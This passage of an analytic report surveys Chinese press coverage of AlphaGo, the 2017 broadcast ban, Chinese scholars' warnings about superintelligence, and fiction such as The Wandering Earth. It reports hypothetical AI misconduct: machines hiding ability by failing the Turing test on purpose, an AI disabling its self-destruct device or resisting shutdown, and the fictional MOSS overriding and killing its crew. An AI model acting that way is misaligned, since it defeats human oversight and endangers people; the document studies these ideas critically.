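### Was the Chinese press calmer?

Chinese press coverage of Lee's match was more likely than American coverage to present AlphaGo as non-threatening. Culture may explain part of the difference, since Confucians valued Go as training in character, and people who play for that reason lose less when a machine plays better. Yang Rong, a retired player and former captain of Ke's team, told The World of Chinese that AlphaGo made moves that teachers forbid when children try them, and he wondered whether strict training had held players back. But Chen Yi's idea that Go measures the nation's strength is part of the same culture, and it should have made a defeat more alarming. Lee was Korean, so Chinese newspapers had no national defeat to explain in 2016.

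State ownership is another possible reason, since editors at party-state newspapers had a motive to reassure readers about a technology the government wanted to develop. But it doesn't explain Cai's nightmare in *China Daily*, or the reassuring scientists on Phoenix, a commercial site. The choice of interviewees may matter more. Chinese reporters often asked AI researchers, who tended to be dismissive of the risk in America too. Zhu Yehua cites Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg against the threat theory, and Hawking and Musk, who were not AI researchers, in its favour.

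A comparison with newspapers in Taiwan, which shares the Go tradition but has no Communist Party-owned press, would help separate the effects of culture on coverage from those of press ownership. A calm article about Go shows little about whether its author would have been allowed to discuss human extinction.

### May 2017

Ke played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, a town near Shanghai, on 23, 25 and 27 May. Google held the event jointly with the Chinese Go Association and the Zhejiang sports bureau, according to Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017). The match took place in the hall that hosts the government's annual World Internet Conference, and Chinese officials watched the first game, as a Reuters report in Fortune (2017) noted. Few people expected Ke to win. The new AlphaGo was strong enough to give the version that had played Lee a three-stone head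 start.

Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but it was less close than it looked. AlphaGo's designers had trained it to maximise its chance of winning, so it gave up points whenever that made victory safer, whereas a human player who is far ahead usually wins by more. This was a harmless example of a machine pursuing exactly the goal it had been given and surprising people who expected it to play as they would.

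Ke resigned in the second game. During the third, he left the stage for nearly 20 minutes, and word spread through the audience that he was crying. The most popular Chinese comment on his defeat, as translated by HackerNoon, was "You lost and you cried. The machine won, but it didn't smile." It had 27,368 likes.

Most Chinese fans had to follow the Wuzhen match without live video. An editor at a Shanghai streaming company told Quartz that her employer had already sent staff to Wuzhen and had to call them back when the ban on live coverage arrived on 19 May. Three journalists said that the authorities had given their organisations the order orally. One was told not to mention Google at all, while another could name Google but not write about its products.

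China Digital Times, a website that collects censorship orders, published a written version of the order, which International Business Times quotes. It required websites to withdraw any live stream they had announced, with the instruction that the match "may not be broadcast live in any form and without exception". The ban also covered text commentary, photographs and accounts run by individuals. Nobody has identified the office that issued the order.

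| | March 2016 | May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | Lee Sedol, South Korea | Ke Jie, China |
| Place | Seoul | Wuzhen |
| Result | AlphaGo won 4–1 | AlphaGo won 3–0 |
| Live video on Chinese platforms | On all the major ones | Forbidden |

The AFP report *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) quotes a Weibo user who asked whether the political environment had become so dangerous that the media couldn't cover something the public cared about.

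### What the order restricted

The usual explanation is Google's quarrel with Beijing. Google closed its Chinese search site in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking. Caixin's *Kasparov-IBM Rivalry Reboots as Google Eyes Global Go Title* (2017) reports that by 2017 the company wanted to return, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had visited a leading Go academy in Beijing. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2017) mentions speculation that the censors wanted to reduce the company's profile, which fits the instructions about Google's name and products.

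But Google had also staged the 2016 match, which Chinese platforms streamed freely. In 2017, by contrast, Google was seeking publicity on Chinese soil, and the player about to lose was Chinese. Google's status is a likelier reason for the restrictions than a wish to spare the country the sight of its champion's defeat, though the government never gave a reason and McDonald called the motive unclear. National embarrassment wouldn't explain an order to leave out Google's products, and news of the result spread widely. The China Project's *The Communist Youth League will help you find love* (2017) put Ke's defeat among the week's most discussed topics on Chinese social media.

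Fear of talk about dangerous AI explains the ban much less well. The published order lists ways of showing the match and contains no instruction about what people may say about AI. The 2016 match had caused plenty of alarm without any ban. On the afternoon of Ke's first defeat, the Shanghai news site Kankanews published a long article that named Google DeepMind, explained how AlphaGo worked and asked which field AI would "invade" next. Enforcement was also looser than the order's wording, since Bilibili and other sites reproduced the moves on their own boards in real time, which a literal reading would have forbidden.

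On the report's scale, the live broadcast counts as removed and talk of machines overtaking humanity counts as tolerated. The order may still have reduced that talk as a side effect, because people no longer had a live event to argue around, as millions had the year before. McDonald found that newspaper reports of the first game were brief, and none he saw mentioned Google.

By the second game, the public was arguing about language instead. A reporter from the state broadcaster CGTN had questioned Ke in rapid English, and he replied that a Chinese reporter should ask a Chinese player in Chinese. CGTN's apology on Weibo drew thousands of comments. Caixin's *Language Brouhaha Overshadows Champ’s Loss to Machine at Game of Go* (2017) observed that a lofty debate about man and machine had given way to nationalism and cultural pride.

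### A Chinese "Sputnik moment"

Some writers think AlphaGo had the same effect on China that Sputnik had on the United States, where the Soviet launch of the first artificial satellite in 1957 came as a shock and led to heavy spending on science. *Was AlphaGo Asia's "Sputnik Moment"?* examines why people in countries with a strong Chinese cultural influence took an unusual interest in AI. Its analysis of searches over time supported the idea that Lee's match was the cause. A second Reuters report, in Fortune (2017), describes AI rising up the Chinese policy agenda after the match and entering the premier's annual work report.

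The dates make Lee's match a more likely influence on government AI policy than Ke's. The work report came out in March 2017, before Ke played in Wuzhen, and the national AI plan followed in July, which left less than two months after his defeat to draft it. Lee's match may have helped persuade officials, but Chinese companies were already investing in AI. Baidu had hired Andrew Ng and opened its Californian laboratory well before AlphaGo played in public. Search data can't show what influenced the people who wrote the plan.

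Attention to extreme risk rose in March 2016, but much of the press then moved on to business. Zhu Yehua's two articles for *科技导报* show the change. In 2016 she devoted much of her report to the AI threat theory. In Zhu Yehua (2017), *AlphaGo“出关”，新一轮人机对战来袭*, she previewed Ke's match without discussing the theory. She quoted Kai-Fu Lee, who thought the contest no longer had scientific significance and expected commercial value in finance, education and medicine. She also warned readers about an "AI bubble".

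This was not necessarily a response to official priorities. Lee's defeat had already shown that a machine could win, and investors had had a year to think about uses. Go players became calmer too. In 2016, Qian Jianlun, who taught the game to preschool children in Wuzhen, had felt a crisis coming. After watching Ke lose, he told MIT Technology Review ("China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future") that he was thinking about how to use AI to help people. The fear outlasted the news coverage, and Chinese scholars continued to debate the danger to humanity after Ke's defeat.

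## Chinese scholars who argued that AI could endanger humanity

In April 2015, almost a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Liu Liyuan, a reporter for the Party-run Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, asked in an article whether AI would be humanity's "Terminator". The main interviewee, the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan, called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things people were doing. Two years later, he told the newspaper's lecture audience that merging with machines might be a gentle way of exterminating humanity.

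Hawking and Musk could warn that AI might endanger humanity as honoured foreign guests, but Jiang headed an institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Over the next few years, other scholars in similar posts published their own warnings, but disagreed about where the danger would come from and what anyone could do about it.

### Machines that fail the test on purpose

Jiang disputed the argument that machines cannot surpass humans because they only imitate them. He replied that no theorem proves this and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He accepted that the machines of 2015 were nowhere near human ability, but he thought breakthroughs were unpredictable. According to forecasts he had seen, a machine with human-level ability would take two to thirty years to become a superintelligence. He expected people to begin losing control when machines reached human-level ability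 and to lose it completely after that.

Jiang illustrated the worry with a chess program on his own computer, which kept improving by studying strong players' games on the internet. Eventually he won fewer than one game in five. Then he found an old line of play from the Ming dynasty that was missing from the online databases, and his success rate rose to 70 percent. A programmer could have closed the gap with a rule telling the program to learn from its opponent after several defeats. Jiang wondered whether a program might one day write such a rule for itself. He admitted there was no evidence of this yet, but he feared that people wouldn't recognise it when it happened and that clear signs would come too late. If machines ever rebelled, he said, they would agree among themselves never to pass the Turing test, to keep people off their guard.

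The joke's serious point is that a test measures ability only if the machine has no reason to do badly, and a machine that wants to avoid interference has a reason. But the idea is hard to use, because any stupid chatbot might then be a clever one hiding its ability. Researchers would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as an examination of the program's internal workings or a record of how earlier, weaker versions behaved, and Jiang proposed neither. He also assumed that the machines would want to rebel, and supported this only with the guess that emotions might appear once a system became complex enough.

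He argued more convincingly that a dangerous AI needs no robot body. A single robot can hold only so much computing power, but a program on the internet can use thousands of computers and order the parts for whatever it is building. William Wang's joke about flat batteries two months later doesn't address a program spread over that many machines.

Liu gave the doubters more space than Jiang. Li Jie, who directed a research centre on machine maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, said that software never thinks for itself and that a program learns only within the field its makers choose. He thought an AI might beat one person but was unlikely to outdo a whole society. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science who had trained in computing, pointed out that scientists could not yet explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 100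 billion. He expected that working out most of how the brain functions would take decades, perhaps a century or more.

Chen's estimate matters only if engineers have to copy the brain, and the builders of later language models did not. He argued more convincingly for the other side, saying that human knowledge is full of conflicting values and that nobody can control which of them a machine will form once it has absorbed that knowledge. This worry does not depend on machines rebelling, and it applies better than anything else in the article to systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

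The official science journal *科技导报* reprinted the piece in its special issue for the 2015 World Robot Conference. The editors replaced the Terminator headline with a milder one, "Will intelligent robots surpass humans?"

### Why raise a tiger?

Jiang had his longest public argument with scientists at the 2017 lecture where Yu Hai answered Harari. About 300 people attended, and *Wenhui Daily* printed the debate on 18 July.

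Jiang began by questioning AI experts' assurances that new technology creates new jobs. The same experts, he said, predict that machines will be able to do more than 90 percent of all jobs, so he asked whether the new jobs would be among them. He thought mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and might end with AI destroying humanity, but he did not explain how instability would lead to that outcome. The only thing he added, in answer to a factory personnel manager, was that people without work would have unlimited time to build up grievances.

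Yu, the chair, said that a technology that ended in extinction would violate the highest principle, that of existence. The neuroscientist Lin Longnian said that either humans would wipe out AI or AI would wipe out humans, with a 50 percent chance of each. Jiang asked why anyone should build such systems at all, and said that people had to stop some technologies at the source.

Lin answered that American and British scientists would carry on without China. He said a country that stopped its science would fall back to China's position a century earlier, when it was backward and foreign powers beat it, or another country would destroy it. Jiang conceded the point. He recalled that Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to develop the atomic bomb because Nazi Germany might get there first, and had later signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. In a new book, Jiang had put AI among the controversial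 technologies that a country now has no choice but to develop. He said China should build military AI in the same spirit as it had built its nuclear bombs and first satellite.

The comparison with the bomb doesn't fit the danger he had described. A bomb doesn't act on its own, so a government can reasonably want one because its rival has one. If the danger is that an AI stops obeying its owners, the country that builds it first may be the first to lose control of it. Lin's argument works for weapons that stay under their owners' control, but neither man asked whether a superintelligence would. Neither proposed an agreement between countries, although Jiang had just mentioned Einstein's declaration.

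Jiang then asked the computer scientist Wei Hui what he thought he could do about harms from AI. Wei's lecture had mentioned one such harm, the problem of deciding who is guilty when a driverless car has an accident. Wei said that scientists' understanding of these harms was still shallow, so they would keep pushing the technology forward. He gave the example of a car that reads traffic lights from a website, which someone could hack, and said that engineers who had never tried the idea would want to try it. Jiang replied that people who say the tiger is still small and far from eating anyone should decide whether to raise a tiger before they start.

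Wei did accept one limit, suggesting that a law like those on cloning might require researchers to stop when they reached the point of simulating human consciousness. Jiang repeated his remark about the Turing test, which is a fair objection to that plan because a laboratory can't stop at consciousness if the machine conceals it. Lin also disagreed with Wei, because he expected conscious robots to become a major field in which every country would invest.

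Jiang also criticised policy, saying that local governments should not encourage factories to install robots merely to cut costs, let alone issue policies to promote the practice. The newspaper printed this two days before the State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI.

### Huang Tiejun's superbrain and Zhou Zhihua's refusal

Huang Tiejun had raised the subject before Jiang. His essay asking whether humans could build a "superbrain" appeared in the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* on 7 January 2015, two weeks before Urban posted the first part of his. According to Logogram's summary, Huang argued that engineers could approximate the human brain in hardware or in simulation and that technology was improving exponentially, so within ten years people would know whether machines could surpass them.

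Huang expected a superbrain to be less narrow-minded than people are, and thought it might let humanity escape the limits of the body and merge into a more magnificent stage of evolution. He admitted this might be too optimistic, and ended with his own classical Chinese translation of Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead.

His hope depends on intelligence leading to generosity, but Bostrom denies that it must. A machine modelled on a human brain could inherit human cruelty as easily as human kindness. Huang also looked forward to a merger much like the one Jiang called a gentle extermination. Neither could have persuaded the other without first agreeing on what makes someone human.

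Zhou Zhihua, the Nanjing University computer scientist, had told Phoenix in 2016 that AI research could not produce a threat. In January 2018 he wrote about strong AI in the China Computer Federation's magazine, which had also published Wang's attack on the singularity. He used the term to mean a machine with a mind and consciousness of its own. He argued that mainstream researchers had never tried to build such a machine and that their existing techniques would not turn into one by themselves. Even if strong AI were possible, he wrote, serious researchers should not try to build it, because there would be no reason to expect a machine with its own will to be content to serve people.

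This is consistent with what Zhou had said in 2016. He thought ordinary AI was safe because it was not strong AI, and that strong AI was dangerous enough that nobody should make it. Few critics of the AI threat theory rejected a whole line of research as he did, and he was one of China's best-known machine learning specialists.

Zhou's argument has a gap because "strong AI" can mean either a conscious machine or one with general ability. Nobody has shown that any machine is conscious, but companies did achieve general ability with mainstream techniques, by training ordinary neural networks on more and more data. Researchers could therefore have followed Zhou's rule exactly and still built a very capable system, which might be hard to control whether or not it was conscious. He also did not say who would enforce the rule on a laboratory that disagreed.

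Huang disagreed in the next issue of the magazine. He had already described his preferred route to general AI, imitating the brain with a neurocomputer, in a 2017 academic article. The public seems to have been closer to his view than to Zhou's. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, found that most of their Chinese respondents thought strong AI was possible and that people should develop it. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was more cautious than most respondents. In a February 2026 interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, which China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he explained why safety should come first.

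### Zhao Tingyang's conditions for safety

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went further than Zhou in saying what would make a superintelligence safe. He had told *The Paper* that AI could escape human control only if it could reflect on itself as a whole system. In April 2018 he published a long essay in the journal *哲学动态* on the "near worries" and "distant concerns" of AI. Ding devoted an issue of his newsletter, titled *The Bostrom of China?*, to a translation. Ding, then a graduate student at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, had not heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay. A professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China.

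The near worries were a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, the effect of machines on relations between people, and AI weapons. The distant concern was superintelligence, which Zhao treated as a threat to humanity's existence. He wrote that it might bring an irreparable end to humanity, or at least to human history. According to Ding, he wanted several conditions in place:

- People need a practically boundless source of energy, such as extremely efficient solar power, so that they and the superintelligence don't compete for resources.
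- Engineers should build in a kind of bomb that destroys the AI if it tries to change its own programming.
- The world needs a new kind of politics, which Zhao calls "all-under-heaven" (天下, *tianxia*), an old Chinese term for the whole world that he uses for a political order including everyone.

Abundant energy would remove one motive for conflict, so a machine with modest needs might leave people alone. But abundant energy would do little to restrain a machine with an open-ended goal, such as Turry in Urban's story.

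The self-destruct device targets a more important step in the argument, because runaway self-improvement would turn a manageable program into an unmanageable one. A company could test the device on weak systems before anyone relied on it. But a capable AI might leave its own program untouched and write a better one elsewhere, without the device. A machine with a badly chosen goal could also do great harm without changing its own program, and it would have the same reason to disable the device as to stop people from switching it off.

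Competition is another difficulty. A company that left out the bomb could let its AI improve itself and might overtake the companies that included it, so the device would work only if every serious developer adopted it. Zhao's political condition, a world order that includes everyone, is therefore important to his proposal. Lin Longnian had taken the rivalry between countries as a fact that China must adapt to, but Zhao thought it had to change. He offered no quick way to change it, however, and a self-improving AI might arrive long before such a world order.

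*How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (Zhao, 2019) developed the idea from Zhao's interview. He argued that the danger will come from AI's self-consciousness, not its capacity. By self-consciousness he meant an AI's ability to reflect on its own system and remake it with new rules, especially if it could invent a language as powerful as a human one. This explains why he tied his bomb to self-modification.

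### An engineering answer in 2021

Huang Tiejun returned to the problem in 2021 with six co-authors. Their paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises the government, and came out of a consulting project for the academy. They opened by warning that humanity might face major safety risks in an age of strong AI. They asked what engineers should do about these risks, whereas Jiang and Zhao had asked whether machines would turn against people.

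They identified three sources of risk: nobody can explain how the models reach their results, the algorithms and hardware may fail, and a system might develop an autonomous consciousness that people can't control. They proposed judging how dangerous a system was by its capabilities, motives and behaviour. While the technology was still in research, they argued, scientists should check its theoretical foundations, make the models explainable, strictly limit the values built into them and agree on technical standards. Once it was in use, people should guard against human misuse and error, choose the system's motives and give it human values. They also called for international cooperation and for training more specialists in strong AI.

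Logogram notes that the three sources roughly match a familiar list in Western AI safety research, but finds the details confused. The authors recommend methods that would help an AI develop human-like consciousness, although elsewhere they say that consciousness allows it to escape control. They propose to instil human values with evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants of a program and keep the best. Then they say that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult, and that the only real route is to copy an entire brain.

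These faults are serious, and nobody could have built a safe system by following the plan. The paper was still an advance on the earlier warnings, because it treated loss of control as a technical problem with parts that researchers could work on separately, and because two of its three sources of risk do not depend on whether a machine is conscious.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua University in the 1970s, made the same point more sharply at a conference in Wuzhen in 2022. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He meant that engineers couldn't reliably steer the neural networks they already had. Zhang was also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security, so he had a commercial reason to stress the problem,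 and he was talking mainly about present dangers such as fraud with faked videos. Still, if engineers can't control simple systems, there is little reason to be confident that they can control stronger ones.

### People who evolve with their machines

Some scholars who mentioned extinction did not think it likely. In June 2019, Han Shuifa (韩水法), a philosopher at Peking University, published a long article on humanism in the age of AI in *中国社会科学*, a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences journal that is among the most prestigious in the country. On the first page he wrote that AI might produce a superintelligence surpassing people in every respect, which would put them at risk of domination, enslavement or even extermination.

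Some people proposed giving machines moral principles in advance, but Han wrote that a machine able to copy and upgrade itself might also discard them. He was still optimistic, because he thought the pessimists were wrong to imagine machines improving without end while people stayed the same. People had enlarged their own abilities by building the machines, he argued, and would go on changing through gene editing, implants and direct connections between brains and computers. He asked readers to imagine early humans who refused to cook food because it would alter their bodies and make some individuals cleverer than others, and argued that if they had succeeded, nobody would be here to discuss AI.

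He also doubted Bostrom's picture of a single superintelligence ruling the world. He argued that human knowledge and consciousness are produced by groups, so machines that resemble people would need to cooperate and form societies of their own.

Han's argument is weakest on speed. He wrote that if people stopped developing, AI would stop too and could threaten nobody. That was true while people did all the designing, but the argument about superintelligence concerns a machine that takes over the design work. Such a machine could produce a new version of itself in weeks, while a person's genes change once in a generation. Implants might narrow the gap, though Han himself warned that someone could use them to control or poison a brain, and that people with exchangeable memories might no longer know who they were. Jiang had raised the same problem of implanted memories in 2017. A society of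 machines is also not obviously safer than a single machine, since its members could cooperate and leave people out.

### Two Marxist accounts

Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua, thought machines would learn from capitalism to be dangerous. His April 2019 *Wenhui Daily* lecture, "Who's Afraid of AI?", was mostly about privacy and the power of technology companies. A student then asked whether a driverless car had the right to decide who dies, given Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Feng replied that Asimov's laws assume a master-slave relationship, which machines might not accept once they surpassed people in many fields.

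He added that people are not a community with a single interest, so those who train machines will give them different values. He said the first principle of capitalist society is self-interest, and a machine that learned it would fight for its own interests and become a "rational robot", like the rational individual of economics textbooks. *Wenhui Daily* reported him as saying that this would be the beginning of humanity's ruin. He told another questioner that he expected machines to become a new species on a path people couldn't control, perhaps with humans as their pets.

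In the lecture, he described how companies make what he called hard rules. A law needs public consultation and persuasion, but phone users must press "agree" to get a service. He compared this to the railings down the middle of Chinese roads, which keep drivers in their lanes without anyone having to teach them the traffic code. He feared that wealth would become more concentrated if companies set most of the rules. He suggested state ownership of data as an alternative, and thought advanced technology might make a planned economy, and eventually communism, workable.

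Feng was right that machines can pick up the values of those who train them, which also worried Chen Zifu. But a machine could resist being switched off without learning selfishness from people. Feng's remedy, a computer-planned economy, may even increase the danger. He predicted that machines would make legal rules so complicated that only other machines could contest them. A computer that planned a whole economy would be at least as hard to check, and losing control of it would do more harm than losing control of any other system.

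Yuan (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, started from Marx and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the machines. Yuan, who taught at the School of Marxism of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, quoted Hawking and Zhao Tingyang among those who feared the end of humanity, and replied that they were treating AI as a kind of person. He argued that people are distinguished by practice (实践), the purposeful activity by which they change the world and themselves. A builder, for example, pictures the house before starting work. AI, in Yuan's view, has no purposes, needs or understanding and only carries out instructions, as when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. He concluded that AI could not surpass people in every respect, let alone rule them.

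Yuan argued that the real danger came from the mode of production, meaning the way a society organises ownership and work. Under capitalism, AI would put workers out of their jobs, let a rich minority upgrade their own bodies, and produce weapons with which states might destroy humanity. He thought this was the true reason Hawking feared extinction. Under socialism, AI would give everyone free time. Some risks, such as crime, would remain, but they would be controllable and would not threaten human survival. He concluded that China had an unmatched institutional advantage in avoiding AI's risks.

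Yuan's account of war is somewhat persuasive, and Hawking had talked in Beijing about autonomous weapons. Yuan's argument about machines is weaker, because the case for extreme risk requires only a machine that carries out instructions, like the program told to lower carbon dioxide readings. This holds under any system of ownership, since a socialist ministry can also give a powerful system a badly chosen goal. Yuan also doesn't discuss how a socialist country would protect itself from an AI that someone else had built.

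Yuan's tone shows how much the discussion had changed. When Chinese publications still denounced "Soviet revisionists", the editors of a journal at the same university had attacked the belief that machines can think as a reactionary social trend. Yuan rejected a similar belief in an academic article with references, and did not accuse the people who held it of anything.

### Where they published, and what happened to them

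| Scholar | Source of the danger | Proposal | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang Xiaoyuan | Machines gain abilities and a will that people fail to notice | Stop some technologies at the source, but develop military AI reluctantly | *Wenhui Daily*, 2015 and 2017 |
| Huang Tiejun | Models that people can't explain, rely on or control | Technical standards, explicable models, human values | *China Reading Weekly*, 2015; Chinese Academy of Engineering journal, 2021 |
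| Zhou Zhihua | A conscious machine would not be content to serve | Don't build strong AI | China Computer Federation magazine, 2018 |
| Zhao Tingyang | A machine that can reflect on and rewrite its own rules | Abundant energy, a self-destruct device, a new world politics | *哲学动态*, 2018; *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, 2019 |
| Feng Xiang | Machines learn self-interest from capitalist society | State ownership of data, a planned economy | *Wenhui Daily*, 2019 |

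There is no report that anyone removed these texts or punished their authors. Huang went on to lead the Beijing Academy of AI. *Wenhui Daily* invited Jiang back after the 2015 article and published his debate with scientists over two days. The *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* published Zhao's paper on self-consciousness and, two years later, Yuan's reply to fears like his. In 2022 the Commercial Press, one of China's oldest publishing houses, published Zhao's essays as a book. Zhou reviewed it for English readers in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Routledge's translation, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind*, includes the 2018 essay in its first part, "Before ChatGPT".

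Most of this discussion was tolerated rather than promoted, but two cases come close to promotion. An official science journal reprinted the article about Jiang for a robot conference, though the article also covered sceptics' views at length. The 2021 paper is the clearer case because a state academy commissioned the project behind it and published the result.

A philosophy journal had a much smaller audience than Hawking or Harari, and officials may have paid little attention to it. A specialist's freedom to write there is therefore weaker evidence of official tolerance than Jiang's freedom to write in a daily newspaper. Only a minority of Chinese philosophers were concerned with extinction. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* reports that many of them worried more about human autonomy and the loss of meaning in life. But the subject did reach the top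 of the state. Tan's 2018 lecture to the standing committee of the national legislature, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, sorted opinions of AI into an "angel" camp and a "devil" camp.

None of these scholars suggested that the Chinese state might build an AI that escapes human control. Jiang criticised local governments, but only for subsidising factory robots. Feng came closest to discussing the state's own systems. He told his Shanghai audience that big Chinese cities had a surveillance camera every 50 metres. He said this might be worrying for privacy, then credited the cameras with a sharp fall in violent crime.

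## Science fiction and Bilibili videos about AI out of control

In his 1989 novel *China 2185*, Liu Cixin imagines something close to what the scholars left out, a Chinese government losing control of a machine. Liu, then a young computer engineer and later China's most celebrated science fiction writer, describes a digital uprising that the government can end only by switching off the country's networks.

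### Copied minds in the network

Liu Cixin's novel *China 2185* opens at night in Tiananmen Square, where a young man enters Mao Zedong's mausoleum and scans Mao's brain. The prologue, available in English as *A translation of the prologue from „China 2185“ by Liu Cixin* (2019), describes how scanners record the brain's molecular structure and a computer then simulates how the molecules would behave. The man's institute has already tried this with a bottle of milk, and the simulated milk went sour after three days. He has also scanned five other dead brains.

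Song (2015) writes in *After 1989* that the trouble comes from the copy of an ordinary old man, not Mao's. The old man's copy replicates itself millions of times and founds a "Republic of Huaxia" (an ancient name for China) in cyberspace. The republic lasts 850 years for its citizens but two hours for everyone else, so they live almost four million times faster than the officials dealing with them. Song writes that the government shuts down the entire internet, while Hang Tu writes in *Long Live Chairman Mao* that it cuts the national power supply.

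Like the runaway AI in the argument about superintelligence, Liu's old man copies himself and moves too fast for anyone to negotiate with him. His motives are human, though, so the novel has no machine with a badly chosen goal. Pulling the plug also stops him, whereas it would not stop Gu Xianfeng's undeletable AlphaGo.

No publisher has released the novel as a book, although a Chinese science fiction site posted the text in August 2014. Nobody has documented a publisher refusing it. The most likely obstacles are that the novel features Mao and that it depicts an uprising, and Liu finished it two months before the Tiananmen crackdown. Song notes that the printed version of Liu's later novel *The Three-Body Problem* omits Mao's name and moves a scene of Red Guards humiliating a physicist from the opening to a less prominent place.

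### An AI that decides to eliminate humanity

Chinese publishers printed stories in which machines turn on people. In December 2017, the government's *Science and Technology Daily* called AI the year's theme in Chinese science fiction and highlighted two novels. In Han Song's *驱魔* ("Exorcism"), an AI called Siming runs a hospital ship full of old men on a red sea. It discovers that the world is sick, not the patients, and decides to eliminate humanity. The hero comes to suspect that people have long been living in a virtual world the AI created. In Chi Hui's *2030·终点镇* ("2030: Terminus Town"), an AI manipulates people into killing one another but also helps them find out the truth.

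Siming illustrates the argument about superintelligence better than most of the scholars did, because it doesn't rebel. It keeps doing its job of dealing with sickness, but its diagnosis leaves no room for people. The review called the novel obscure and gloomy, qualities that probably kept its readership small. Chinese science fiction had long been a marginal genre. Song's 2016 essay on its poetics quotes the writer Fei Dao, who in 2010 compared it to a lonely ambush party lying in a wilderness that few people cared about. This neglect may explain why authors had so much freedom, but it doesn't explain why a ministry's newspaper published a review recommending a novel about the extermination of humanity. That recommendation puts *驱魔* in the promoted grade.

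Hao Jingfang's *人之彼岸*, from the same autumn, is closer to Harari than to Bostrom. The literary agency Andrew Nurnberg's page, *Mirror of Man (Essays and Stories)*, lists six stories and two essays, one of them about how far away super AI is. The synopses on Goodreads describe machines that get into people's private lives. An inventor too busy to see his girlfriend gives her a dress that shows an AI copy of his face, which talks to her. A dying woman comes home from hospital miraculously cured, and her son wonders whether she is still his mother. An AI butler is the only one present when someone stabs its inventor. In "The Island of Man", an astronaut away for 120 years wakes up to find a stranger about to put a chip in his brain.

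### MOSS

Far more people saw a dangerous AI in Frant Gwo's film *The Wandering Earth*, which opened on 5 February 2019 and borrows its premise from a story by Liu Cixin. The Sun is about to swallow the Earth, so a world government builds 10,000 giant engines to push the planet towards another star. On the way, the Earth begins to fall towards Jupiter. MOSS, the computer in charge of an accompanying space station, concludes that the planet is lost and starts turning the station into an ark to seed a new world. It blocks attempts by a Chinese astronaut, Liu Peiqiang, to override it, and the station's automatic defences kill his Russian colleague. Liu Peiqiang then starts a fire to disable MOSS and flies the station into a jet of burning gas, which saves the Earth and kills him.

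MOSS acts without malice. Its goal, the survival of something from Earth, is sensible, but it sacrifices billions of people because it underestimates their chances. For most of the film the crew can't correct it. The film presents loss of control in a form that a large audience could follow, although it attributes MOSS's mistake to excessive caution and lets one brave man correct it.

The state backed the film from the start. Regulators approved the script filing in July 2016, and the state-owned China Film Group produced and distributed it. It earned about 700 million dollars, nearly all of it in China, and was the first science fiction film to win the Golden Rooster, one of the country's main film prizes (Guangming Daily, 2020). A commentary in *People's Daily* praised the film for showing mankind changing its destiny together. ChinaFile's *Same Old China Story Keeps Chinese Sci-Fi Earthbound*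 connects its success with Xi Jinping's instruction to "tell China's story well". The film therefore belongs in the promoted grade, but the officials who promoted it were honouring Chinese film-making and collective sacrifice, and none of the praise mentions what it might mean for a computer to overrule its crew.

Gwo went further in the prequel, where MOSS creates the crises it uses to steer humanity. He began shooting the film in October 2021, and it opened in January 2023, three months before the leadership's first signal on extreme risk. *The Ignition of Species Being*, in Bright Lights Film Journal, interprets MOSS as a benefactor to which people hand themselves over as they would to a god, because they can't settle their own disagreements.

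### What officials wanted from science fiction

Song describes how science fiction writers began adding dark reflections on Chinese politics to their stories after the Cultural Revolution, until the campaign against "spiritual pollution" silenced them in the 1980s. By 2020 the government was trying to repeat Gwo's success. On 7 August the China Film Administration and the China Association for Science and Technology issued ten measures covering production, screening and special effects, according to Xinhua's *China to further promote development of sci-fi films* (2020). Guangming Daily's explanation of the measures lists tax relief, loans, science fiction sections at film festivals and screenings for schoolchildren.

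The film administration is part of the Party's Central Publicity Department (Boing Boing, 2020), and the document puts the study of Xi Jinping Thought first. It also calls for films that "highlight Chinese values" and "disseminate scientific thought", in the translation that Cartoon Brew quotes. Social media users joked about "positive energy", the usual phrase for content that suits the Party. KrASIA's *China’s authorities have new ideas for science fiction films with Chinese characteristics* quotes an unnamed person in the industry who pointed out that the genre's most famous stories are about "evil corporations and failing governments".

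The reported text of the guidance doesn't mention AI or forbid stories about human extinction, but there was pressure on tone. A newspaper run by the science ministry, presumably *Science and Technology Daily*, complained that foreign science fiction films had been going in the wrong direction for years because they were pessimistic about the future. Less than three years earlier, *Science and Technology Daily* had recommended Han Song's novel about a homicidal hospital ship. The two articles don't quite contradict each other, since a film can reach a hundred million people, far more than a difficult novel. The prequel, with its more sinister MOSS, went into production after the guidance, so pessimism about machines was evidently still allowed in a film that ended with humanity pulling together.

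### Foreign machines, and a blacklist

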